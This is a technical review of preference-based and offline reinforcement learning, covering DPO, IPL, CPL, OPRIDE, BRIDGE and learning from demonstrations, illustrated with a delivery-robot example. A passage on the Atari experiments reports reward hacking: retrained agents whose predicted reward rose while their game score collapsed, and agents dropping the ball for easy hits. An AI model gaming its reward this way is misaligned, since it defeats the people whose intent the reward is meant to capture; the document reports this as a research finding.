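Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, gets rid of the reward model with a few lines of algebra. It starts from the objective in the third stage of the InstructGPT pipeline, the expected reward minus β times the log ratio to a reference policy π_ref. For a given prompt x, the policy that maximises this is

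$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. It becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*, which is largest when π equals π*.

The formula isn't much use on its own, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

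$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Writing y⁺ for the answer the person chose and y⁻ for the other, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

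The formula uses only probabilities that the language model already computes, so training needs no reward model and no new answers. With β = 0.1, the two log ratios must differ by 10 before the formula predicts a 73% preference. In a pair of 300-token answers, a 1.7% rise in the probability of each preferred token and a 1.7% fall for each rejected one produce that difference.

### Tasks with many steps

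The derivation treats a whole answer as a single action, which works for text but not for a drive, where chance also affects the outcome. A policy can't make a drive more likely to be lucky, so the formula for π* doesn't hold for whole trajectories in general.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh published in 2023, gets around this by using values. A Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so we can turn the relation around:

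$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

For a given policy, each set of Q-values implies exactly one reward function, so IPL trains a Q network without a separate reward network. For every labelled pair of clips, it adds up the implied rewards for each clip and adjusts the Q-values until the preferred clip has the higher total. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions with high Q-values.

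Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, removes the values too. It assumes that people judge regret, so they prefer the clip whose actions have the larger total advantage over what the best policy would do. If the best policy is defined with a bonus of size α for keeping its choices random, the advantage of an action is exactly α log π*(a | s). Leaving out discounting, the loss becomes

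$$L_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big).$$

This is like cloning the preferred clip while making the commands in the other less likely. With α = 0.1 and clips of 100 steering commands, if the log probability per command is on average 0.2 higher in one clip than in the other, the predicted chance that it is the preferred clip is 88%.

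CPL is the simplest to run, since it needs neither value estimates nor a model of the building. However, its preference loss uses only the steps in labelled clips. With ten pairs, that is 2,000 commands, and the rest of the log can be used only for ordinary cloning. IPL and the reward-model route can both learn values from unlabelled transitions.

### How the pairs, the loss and the reference affect the result

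*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO and many of its variants as a single family. Each method computes the difference between two log ratios and feeds it to a loss function. The methods differ mainly in the loss, the policy in the denominator of the ratios and any extra constraint.

The choice of pairs matters because the loss depends only on the answers in those pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data compare only A with B. A policy with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% has the same loss as one with 0.4%, 0.2% and 99.4%, since A is twice as likely as B in both. If C is gibberish, the second policy is useless. Early stopping and adding a cloning term on good answers both limit this drift.

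The guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues prove therefore depends on coverage. A policy's squared errors on the answers the target policy would write must be at most C times its squared errors on the sampled answers. If the target often writes a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the data, C can be as high as 100. Even with good coverage, the target is only the best policy that this family of losses can reach, and earlier work cited in the paper shows that this policy can perform worse than one trained online.

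The curvature of the loss function matters because it determines how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from the optimum. DPO's logistic loss is nearly flat when the scaled gap between the preferred and rejected answers is large. At a gap of 5, its curvature is about 1/38 of what it is at 0, so policies with quite different probabilities get almost the same loss. IPO, a variant with a squared loss, sets a target for the gap and has the same curvature everywhere. In a small experiment on summarising text, IPO did better than DPO, as the theory predicted.

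The reference policy acts as a prior. If it gives answer A a probability of 1% and answer B 10%, and A's reward is one point higher, then with β = 1 the optimal DPO policy still produces B almost four times as often as A, although people prefer A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, A becomes about 2,200 times as likely as B. Some variants drop the reference policy to save computation, but in the summarisation experiment this made the trained policy slightly but consistently worse.

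### How much the preferences add

Shin and colleagues tested the reward-model approach on D4RL, using a program that supplied preferences by comparing the clips' true returns. Most of the results used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a weighted form of behavioural cloning in which an action counts for more if the return that followed it was better than usual for that state. When all rewards are zero, no action is better than usual, so every weight is 1 and AWR is identical to behavioural cloning. The zero-reward runs therefore also serve as a cloning baseline to compare with the learned and true rewards. The scores below are rescaled so that training on the true reward gives 100 and random actions give 0.

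| Task | Cloning (zero reward) | Constant reward | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | −16 | 86 |
| Merging traffic, random data | −73 | −73 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 83 | 104 | 94 |

In the mazes, the recordings show a ball travelling between random points, so there is no single behaviour worth copying. Training on 10 and 15 comparisons closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, preference training also scored close to 100, but training on a constant reward did about as well, so those scores can't be credited to the preferences.

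Replacing the true reward with a trivial one caused a substantial loss in performance, by the researchers' threshold, on only five of the 17 datasets. When the data came only from experts, agents trained with trivial rewards often performed at expert level.

The results also depend on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah data from a mixture of policies, replacing the true reward with zeros lowered AWR's score from 4,138 to 3,830, while CQL's fell from 5,603 to −512. All these averages come from only three training runs. Disagreement-based questions beat random ones by 15 points in the medium maze, but the lead shrinks to one point with an average that gives less weight to outliers.

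A pilot study with six people had similar results. Each person answered 100 random questions about the medium maze, and the researchers trained on 15 of the answers at a time. On the original scale, cloning scored 34.5 and training with the true reward scored 134.6. Policies trained on individual people's answers averaged 119.8 when the questions were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by disagreement. Choosing by disagreement helps less when there are only 100 questions to choose from.

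### Why a meaningless reward can work

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to find out why. They used three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards did better than cloning, and occasionally better than agents trained with the true reward.

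The explanation depends on both the algorithm and the data. Pessimistic algorithms assign low values to unrecorded actions and carry those values back to earlier steps, so the agent learns to avoid any action that will eventually take it outside the data. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the recorded situations.

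Suppose operators hit an emergency stop whenever the delivery robot is about to strike the door frame, and the recording ends there. The log has no data on what would happen next, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids those approaches, and would do so even if every reward were zero. A policy trained by behavioral cloning would copy the approaches along with everything else.

Hopper works the same way, because a recording ends when the robot falls. Longer attempts are therefore better, and a constant reward for every step is a decent measure of quality. In HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Wrong rewards there mostly did no better than cloning, which fits the table above.

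Wrong rewards worked less well when the data was more varied, because the agent could stay within the log in many ways and only some were good. A varied log can contain a better policy, but the agent needs a better reward to find it. The bias toward recorded behavior can also produce behavior the owner doesn't want. If every recorded drive keeps to the left of the hall for no good reason, a pessimistic agent will keep left even with a perfect reward.

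The owner can also use the survival instinct deliberately. Li and colleagues deleted all the unsafe transitions from logs in a safety benchmark and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Except on one group of tasks, the agents generally stayed safe and performed comparably to specialised methods. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### The constant-reward control

Before crediting the preferences, the owner should retrain with the same log, algorithm and settings, and change only the rewards:

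- **Constant:** every transition gets the same reward. It's worth trying zero, a positive number and a negative number, because a positive constant favours long attempts and a negative one favours short ones.
- **Shuffled:** the owner deals out the learned rewards to the transitions at random. This keeps their average and spread but breaks the link to behaviour.
- **Shuffled answers:** the owner swaps the preferred and rejected clips in a random half of the pairs, then refits the reward model and retrains. This also tests whether the reward model's own tendencies are producing the result.

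Suppose the clone delivers 60% of parcels, the policy trained on a constant reward 78%, the shuffled one 75% and the preference-trained one 81%. The preferences would then have added only about 3 percentage points over the constant reward, and most of the gain over the clone would have come from pessimism and the way the recordings end. With 100 test drives per policy, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

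Li and colleagues propose measuring how much a dataset helps on its own by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent gets 80, the value is 5. If that agent gets 20, the value is 1.25. A high value means that the dataset is poorly suited to comparing reward models, even if the policies look good.

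The comparison with a constant-reward control has to measure the quality people judged. If the owner asked which clip showed gentler driving, an agent trained with a constant reward may match one trained from the preferences on deliveries but do much worse on scrapes.

### One judgement for a whole attempt

People often judge only the result. A dispatcher might score each completed drive, or say which of two drives went better, without rating individual moments. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much less efficiently an agent learns from such judgments than from a reward at every step.

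They assume that each step earns between 0 and 1 and that the score for an attempt equals the total on average, with some noise. Their algorithm then comes within ε of the best policy after on the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where C is a coverage coefficient similar to C*. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the H⁴. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the first requirement by 16 and the second by 8. If the owner accepts a gap that is a fixed share of the total, such as 5%, the factors are 4 and 2.

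The extra factor of H comes entirely from combining many rewards into one number. The proof uses a task with two actions and only one possible state at each step, so the agent has nothing to learn about how its actions affect the state.

Replacing scores with preferences keeps the H⁴ in the formula, provided people follow the Bradley-Terry model, but changes the constants in front, which depend on how decisive the choices are. When two attempts have equal total rewards, a small change in reward noticeably changes the probability that a person prefers one of them. When one attempt leads by 10 points, that probability is about 5,500 times less sensitive to a small change, so the person's choice gives almost no information about whether the lead is 10 or 12, while a score would show the difference. Comparing a perfect drive with a crash is therefore a poor way to learn how much a small delay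 matters.

Both results assume that the total is a sum. Learning can be much harder if an attempt counts only when every stage succeeds, because a failure label doesn't show which stages went right. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such all-or-nothing labels can take on the order of 2^H attempts for H stages, even with good coverage. That is about a thousand attempts for 10 stages and a million for 20. In their example, each stage has two options and a random attempt almost never gets all of them right, so nearly every label in the log is a failure.

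The delivery robot probably avoids the extreme case, because a drive has a few stages rather than 600 and the camera shows whether the robot got through the door. The risk is greater for a long proof or a computer program, where an early mistake may not show until the final check. Asking people to mark the first stage that failed, instead of pass or fail for the whole attempt, removes the need to work out which stage was to blame.

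### What the log must contain

Good preference judgements can't make up for behaviour that is missing from the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a policy learned from stored preferences can perform about as well as a target policy, as long as the data cover that target.

The log doesn't have to contain a complete example of the desired behaviour, though. In an experiment by Shin and colleagues, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling only between random points in an open area. One of the researchers compared clips from these trips and preferred counter-clockwise movement. The policy trained on these preferences circled the area continuously, although no recording contained a full lap. In another test, they used 1,000 random attempts with a pole hinged on a cart. The pole was balanced and in view for 23 of 200 steps on average in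 the recordings, and for 111 steps under the policy trained on preferences.

The recorded data contained every piece of the lap, and the algorithm combined them. The data also included movement in the opposite direction, so people had something to reject. If every recorded drive passes through the door at the same speed, the reward model cannot learn from comparisons that people would prefer a slower speed.

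When the log has the right transitions but lacks informative clips, its owner can simulate some. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace and Schölkopf (2024) learn a model of the environment from the log, use it to generate trajectories, and ask for preferences between them. Their method uses pessimistic estimates for situations outside the data, and its guarantee still depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

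### Choosing ten questions

Reward models can disagree strongly about outcomes that don't matter for choosing a good policy. Suppose they disagree about whether it's worse for the robot to get stuck in a storeroom or in a lift. A disagreement-based method would select this comparison as a query, although a good policy goes to neither place.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions by their effect on values instead. They fit several reward models, train a value function V on each, and look for the pair of clips τ₁ and τ₂ that maximises

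$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

If V₁ gives the two clips 0.9 and 0.2 and V₂ gives them 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 1.0. The two functions favour different clips, so the answer will be evidence against one of them.

OPRIDE also guards against errors in the learned reward. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of each training batch where its value estimates vary most. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for 3% of its value instead of 90%, so a doubtful prediction about the future has little influence.

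The main test used simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. Each log held 1,000 attempts, of which 950 came from a policy that acted at random 80% of the time. Every method got ten simulated preferences between 50-step clips. These are the averages over the ten tasks on which Yang and colleagues compared all seven methods:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward models, questions chosen by disagreement | 30 |
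| Transformer reward model, random questions | 31 |
| IPL | 56 |
| CPL | 57 |
| IDRL, an earlier method that also targets the choice of policy | 57 |
| LiRE, which has people rank lists of clips | 61 |
| OPRIDE | 67 |

The direct methods did much better than the basic reward-model method. But OPRIDE, which also uses a reward model, did better than both, so the choice of questions may matter more than whether a method uses a reward model. An ablation on a sweeping task supports this. OPRIDE scored 79, a version with random questions scored 29, and one with disagreement-based questions scored 18.

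Yang and colleagues also ran the wrong-reward control on seven tasks, four of which are in the table's average. On those four, a reward of zero averaged 50. OPRIDE averaged 71 and the two direct methods about 62, but the transformer reward model averaged only 38 and the disagreement method 15. For those last two, training on ten badly chosen preferences seems to have been worse than using none. OPRIDE scored 59 on both pushing an object and pushing a coffee cup, but a reward of zero scored 58 on the first task and 8 on the second, so OPRIDE clearly beat the control only on the coffee cup.

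The score of 58 on the pushing task is hard to explain. IQL, the offline algorithm used here, should behave much like cloning when all rewards are zero, but a separate table gives cloning a score of 1 on that task. The 58 may therefore reflect a difference in the set-up, and the comparison on that task is doubtful.

Larger budgets helped up to a point:

| Task | Cloning | 10 questions | 20 | 30 | 100 |
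|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | 13 | 50 | 76 | 79 | 80 |
| Push an object | 1 | 51 | 77 | 83 | 84 |
| Push a coffee cup | 3 | 57 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Take an object apart | 9 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 38 |

The levelling off agrees with the paper's theory, in which one part of the gap to the best policy shrinks as the number of questions grows and another shrinks as the log grows. On the coffee-cup task, the log is probably the main limit after 30 questions, and 70 more answers bring almost no improvement. The paper doesn't report scores for training on the true reward, which would show how much improvement is still possible.

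To test OPRIDE with real people, Yang and colleagues recruited 15 experienced gamers, who each made 50 comparisons per game on five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest on all five, with 257 on Breakout against 154 for the next best method. The researchers report no constant-reward control for these games, so we can't tell how much of the Breakout score came from the gamers' answers.

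## Starting from demonstrations and refining with feedback

So far the robot has learned either from demonstrations or from judgements of stored clips. If the owner has both operators and raters, the simplest approach is to use them in sequence. The robot first clones the operators' drives, then drives by itself, and the raters compare clips of its attempts. Language-model training follows the same order, with supervised fine-tuning before training on human judgements.

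Without the clone, raters would have little to compare. Suppose getting through the doorway takes 20 commands, and half of the possible commands are acceptable at each step. A robot that steers at random gets through about once in a million attempts, so nearly every pair of clips shows two robots stuck outside. A clone that picks an acceptable command 95% of the time gets through in 36% of attempts, so raters can see what it does on the other side.

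If a policy succeeds with probability p, two of its attempts include one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p). At a success rate of 36%, about 660 of 1,440 random pairs include one of each. At 2% or 98%, only 56 do. At 98%, most of the remaining comparisons are about how the robot drives, since it nearly always arrives.

Starting from the clone also leaves fewer policies worth considering. A robot that already drives sensibly down the hall needs changes in only a few places, so the comparisons can focus on those.

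### Nine Atari games

The founding experiment dates from 2018. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without giving them the score:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine attempts at each game.
2. The agent learned to give the tester's action a higher value than any other action, by a fixed margin.
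3. The agent played, and an annotator compared up to 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its games.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained the agent on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards as well.
5. The agent practised for 50 million steps. The annotator kept comparing new clips, and the researchers updated the reward model every 100,000 steps.

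In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. The full budget was 6,800 labels, and the smaller budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. At the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about nine hours to provide 6,800 labels.

The table gives approximate scores with the full budget. The combined agents also received automatic labels, which the researchers generated from the demonstrations.

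| Game | Demonstrator's average | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
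| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations were decisive in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to do many things right before it scores. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat agents trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations and labels together took about three hours of human time (84 minutes of play and about 90 minutes of labeling), while 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single attempt at the game, improved results significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set.

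But the combined agents beat the demonstrator's average score in only three of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations got the agent started, but even with preferences added, it scored less than a tenth of the demonstrator's average.

The paper gives different counts of the games in which adding preferences improved on imitation alone. The results section reports gains in eight games, all except Private Eye, and in every condition for six of them. The abstract gives seven, as does the discussion for about 1,000 comparisons. Eight probably refers to the larger comparison budgets and seven to the smallest, but the paper doesn't reconcile these numbers. By any of these counts, imitation alone was a weak baseline in most of the games.

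### When one signal harms the other

In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations lowered the score. The tester drove worse than the trained agents, and the rule that favours the tester's actions applied throughout training. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the rule out, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the guidance. An owner whose operators are mediocre can therefore start from the clone and reduce its influence later, but should test this separately on the hardest parts of the route.

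In Private Eye, adding ordinary preferences to demonstrations made agents perform much worse than imitation alone. Points are rare in that game, so in most pairs the agent scored in neither clip and the program labeled the clips equal, which gives a reward model little to learn from.

Automatic labels improved the agent's performance in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. For each clip in the initial comparisons, the researchers drew a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as the better of the two. This produced 1,000 more labels from the first 500 comparisons without extra human labelling. In Private Eye, the agent scored 52,000, compared with 42,500 for a similar agent that learned from the true score.

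These labels assume that the demonstrator is always better. In Breakout, the tester never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall, and the automatic labels lowered the score. For the delivery robot, such labels would build the operators' habits into the reward.

### What changed when people gave the labels

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning, using 6,800 and 3,400 labels. In most games, the agents did about as well as with simulated labels. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

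In Pong and Breakout, the contractors rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Montezuma's Revenge deducts no points for dying, but the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also got 5% to 10% of labels wrong. Simulated mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

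The contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements, although these preferences might have guided it towards new areas. Demonstrations guided it much more reliably. For the delivery robot, this suggests having operators show the way to the desk and asking raters which clip turned out better, without inviting them to reward steps that look promising.

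The researchers then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did far worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed, which is a clear case of reward hacking. In the original runs, the annotator had seen such behaviour in new clips and marked it down before it became established. The owner therefore shouldn't spend all ten hours of human time comparing the first clone's drives.

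The demands on the robot are harder to meet, because 50 million steps at ten commands a second would take 58 days of nonstop driving. Researchers have since looked for ways to get more from the demonstrations and from much less practice.

### Searching only near the clone

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses how demonstrations reduce the number of preference queries a learner needs. The paper's algorithm, BRIDGE, uses the demonstrations to fit a cloned policy and a model of how actions change the state. It then considers only policies within a region around the cloned policy.

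The region contains policies that produce similar trajectories to the clone's. BRIDGE measures similarity with the Hellinger distance, whose square is

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_\tau\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)},$$

where P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies. The result is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. If one policy passes a pillar on the left half the time and another does so 90% of the time, and they are otherwise the same, H² is about 0.11. With n demonstrations, the radius of the region shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations halve it.

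BRIDGE uses preferences to search within the region. It assumes that people judge a trajectory by a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of scrapes and the length of the drive, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison narrows the range of plausible weights. Suppose the region contains a fast policy that sometimes scrapes the door, a careful one, and one that is just as careful but much slower. Once the comparisons show that delays matter, the slowest policy scores lower than the careful one under every plausible weighting, so BRIDGE drops it. It then asks for a comparison of the fast and careful policies, because which one is preferred depends on weights that are still uncertain.

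The theorem bounds the total regret over T questions, which is how far the policies shown to the rater fall short of the best policy, added up over all rounds. (This differs from the regret of a clip, which compared a single stretch of driving with the best possible continuation.) Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)}+\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

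where γ_min is the probability of the rarest state and action that the demonstrator ever visits at a given step. For 100 questions and a γ_min of 0.01, the expression is about 18 with 100 demonstrations and about 2 with 10,000. With unlimited demonstrations it goes to zero.

That limit is less impressive than it looks, because the proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. With enough demonstrations from a perfect driver, cloning alone would work. The theorem therefore shows that demonstrations can reduce the number of questions needed, but not that asking questions can make a robot perform better than its operators.

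Macuglia and colleagues examined imperfect demonstrations in a small grid world by replacing some recorded actions with random ones. The table gives the share of candidate policies that remained in the region.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With 20% random actions, even 1,000 demonstrations hardly narrowed the search, so the first stage saves few questions but also rules out little. A consistent mistake could be worse. If every operator takes a needlessly long route, more recordings shrink the region around that route, and the best policy may end up outside it, where no answer from a rater can bring it back. When the researchers excluded good policies by setting the radius too small on Reacher, a simulated arm, BRIDGE quickly settled on the best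 policy left in the region, but that policy was not good enough.

In experiments on two small discrete tasks and two simulated robots, BRIDGE had lower total regret than either cloning or preference learning alone. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. The set-up also made the search quite easy. In the grid world, BRIDGE chose from fewer than 50 policies, while the method without demonstrations searched those plus enough random ones to make 1,000. For the robots, all the candidates were copies of the clone with noise added to their weights. The experiments show that a short list of candidates near a good clone is quick to search, but they don't show that BRIDGE can find new behaviour.

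### What the clone never tries

A clone can also be too narrow for refinement to work. Suppose operators reverse in 5% of their visits to a blocked doorway. If the log contains ten such visits, there is a 60% chance that none includes a reversal. In that case, a clone that matches the recorded frequencies never reverses, and raters who watch only the clone's drives can't tell it that reversing would have been better.

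*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a clone can be impossible to repair if it gives some actions zero probability. In its constructed tasks, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's return. Longer practice doesn't help, because the clone never takes the action that would reveal the difference. For ε = 0.001, the threshold is only 50 demonstrations, so the result mainly concerns situations that the log hardly covers. Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability causes much the same problem in practice.

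Adding random actions everywhere would fix this at the cost of more collisions at the door. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the log leaves the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. With A possible actions, n(s) recorded visits to state s and n(s, a) records of action a there, they compute

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

and mix a little of this policy into the clone. Suppose there are ten possible commands and every operator went straight. After three visits, the formula gives each of the other nine commands a probability of 7.7%. After 1,000 visits, it gives each of them 0.1%. The researchers prove that the mixture has the same worst-case guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to constants, before any refinement.

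One method for real robots trains several networks on resampled versions of the log and measures how much their predicted commands differ. It then adds noise of that size to the demonstrated commands and trains the clone as usual. In one set of simulated tests, each clone made 2,000 practice attempts, and a value function trained on the successes and failures was used to choose the best of several commands proposed by the clone. The clone trained with added noise reached 81.3% on lifting a cube, against 68.1% for the ordinary clone. It scored 84.5% against 76.9% on moving a can, and 56.8% against 54.4% on putting a square nut on a rod. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere gave 76.1%, 82.4% and 54.2%, so part of the gain comes from variety alone.

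These experiments refined the clone with success rewards, not preferences. The argument about missing actions applies to preferences too, because raters can't prefer a manoeuvre that never appears in the clips. But we don't know how large the benefit would be with human comparisons.

### Letting the demonstrations do the judging

Demonstrations can also replace the raters. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) compare camera images from the robot's own attempts with images from a few reference demonstrations. An algorithm estimates how far each attempt has progressed through the demonstrated stages in the right order. The clip that shows more progress from start to end counts as the better one.

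If one clip takes the robot from 40% to 60% of the route and another takes it from 80% to 85%, the algorithm ranks the first higher. Adding up the progress scores at every step would favour the second because it started further along. On the cube-lifting task, labels based on the gain in progress produced a success rate of 96.7%, compared with 32.0% for labels based on summed scores. The method also compares each clip with several demonstrations and keeps the best match, so it doesn't penalise a robot for taking another valid route.

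Luu and colleagues tested this on the simulated robot-arm tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues used for their human demonstrations. They started from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time and recorded 500 attempts by each. They then refined each policy with a version of CPL, which trains it directly on the pairs. No person labelled the pairs. The table shows how success rates changed with the number of demonstrations in the training pairs.

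| Task | Before refinement | No demonstrations in the pairs | 40 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 44.0% | 32.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Move a can | 42.7% | 64.7% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Square (put a nut on a rod) | 39.3% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 72.0% |

The results in the column without demonstrations still depend on them. The algorithm used 10 to 40 reference demonstrations to decide which clip was better, and only left them out of the clips that the policy trained on. On Lift, this made the policy worse than it was before refinement, although the averages come from three training runs and vary by several points. The policy may have gotten worse because the preferred clip in a pair of the robot's own attempts can still be poor, whereas a demonstration provides good actions to copy.

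On the Square task, cutting the robot's own attempts from 500 to 125 lowered success from 72.0% to 65.7%. Cutting the demonstrations from 120 to 40 lowered it to 56.7%. The demonstrations are worth keeping after the cloned policy is trained, since they may still contribute more than additional attempts by the robot.

The method also worked with much less data on a pretrained robot model with three billion parameters. For each of ten simulated household tasks, the researchers had five demonstrations and 20 attempts by the model. Refinement raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Filtered cloning, which copied the demonstrations and the successful attempts, reached 64.8%, about two thirds of the gain, without using preferences. But unlike the progress method, it requires knowing which attempts succeeded.

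None of the 20 attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove succeeded. The policy's success rate on this task fell from 3.3% to 1.3% after refinement, while filtered cloning left it at 3.3%.

Progress scores can't fully replace raters. They are based on the assumption that the robot moves steadily towards its goal, so a delivery robot's score would fall when it sensibly backs away from a blocked door. They also measure how closely the robot resembles the operators, so training on them is unlikely to correct a fault that every operator shares.

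### Deciding whether to refine

The owner should first check whether the clone ever succeeds from each kind of starting point. A clone that makes no deliveries in 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, so a few more test drives may be worthwhile before giving up on it. If it never gets through a particular door, ten demonstrations at that door will probably help more than hundreds of comparisons between failures. Raters' comparisons are more useful when some attempts succeed and others fail.

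How closely the refined policy should stay to the clone depends on how well the operators perform. If they deliver reliably, keeping their drives in the training data preserves what the clone already does well. If they are slow or often scrape the frame, the owner can run the refinement twice, once with a constant pull towards the demonstrations and once with a pull that fades. Better results from the second run would mean the demonstrations are limiting the robot's performance, as they did in Enduro.

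The owner should also test the refined policy, from the same starting points, against the original clone and a clone retrained on the demonstrations plus the robot's own successful drives, both of which take less work to produce. If the retrained clone does equally well on deliveries and on the qualities that people judged, the human comparisons have added little. If the refined policy does worse than the original clone, the owner can put demonstrations back into the training pairs or check whether raters called most pairs equal.

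A rising score from the reward model isn't evidence of improvement. If that score rises while deliveries fall, the owner should stop training, go back to the last good policy and have people compare clips of the new behaviour before resuming.

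## Fitting one reward to demonstrations and feedback together

When the owner trains in sequence, the demonstrations shape the clone but have no influence on the reward model. If there are only a few comparisons, the reward may be badly estimated, and training on it may move the robot away from the clone's decent behavior. The operators' drives are also evidence of what people want, since operators could have cut the corner at the door and chose not to hundreds of times. Joint fitting estimates a single reward that explains both what the operators did and what the raters preferred.

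### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. A learned reward can be more useful than a clone because it may still apply in places the demonstrations don't cover. If the owner moves the desk, a clone heads for the old spot, while a reward for reaching the desk without a scrape can still guide training on a new route.

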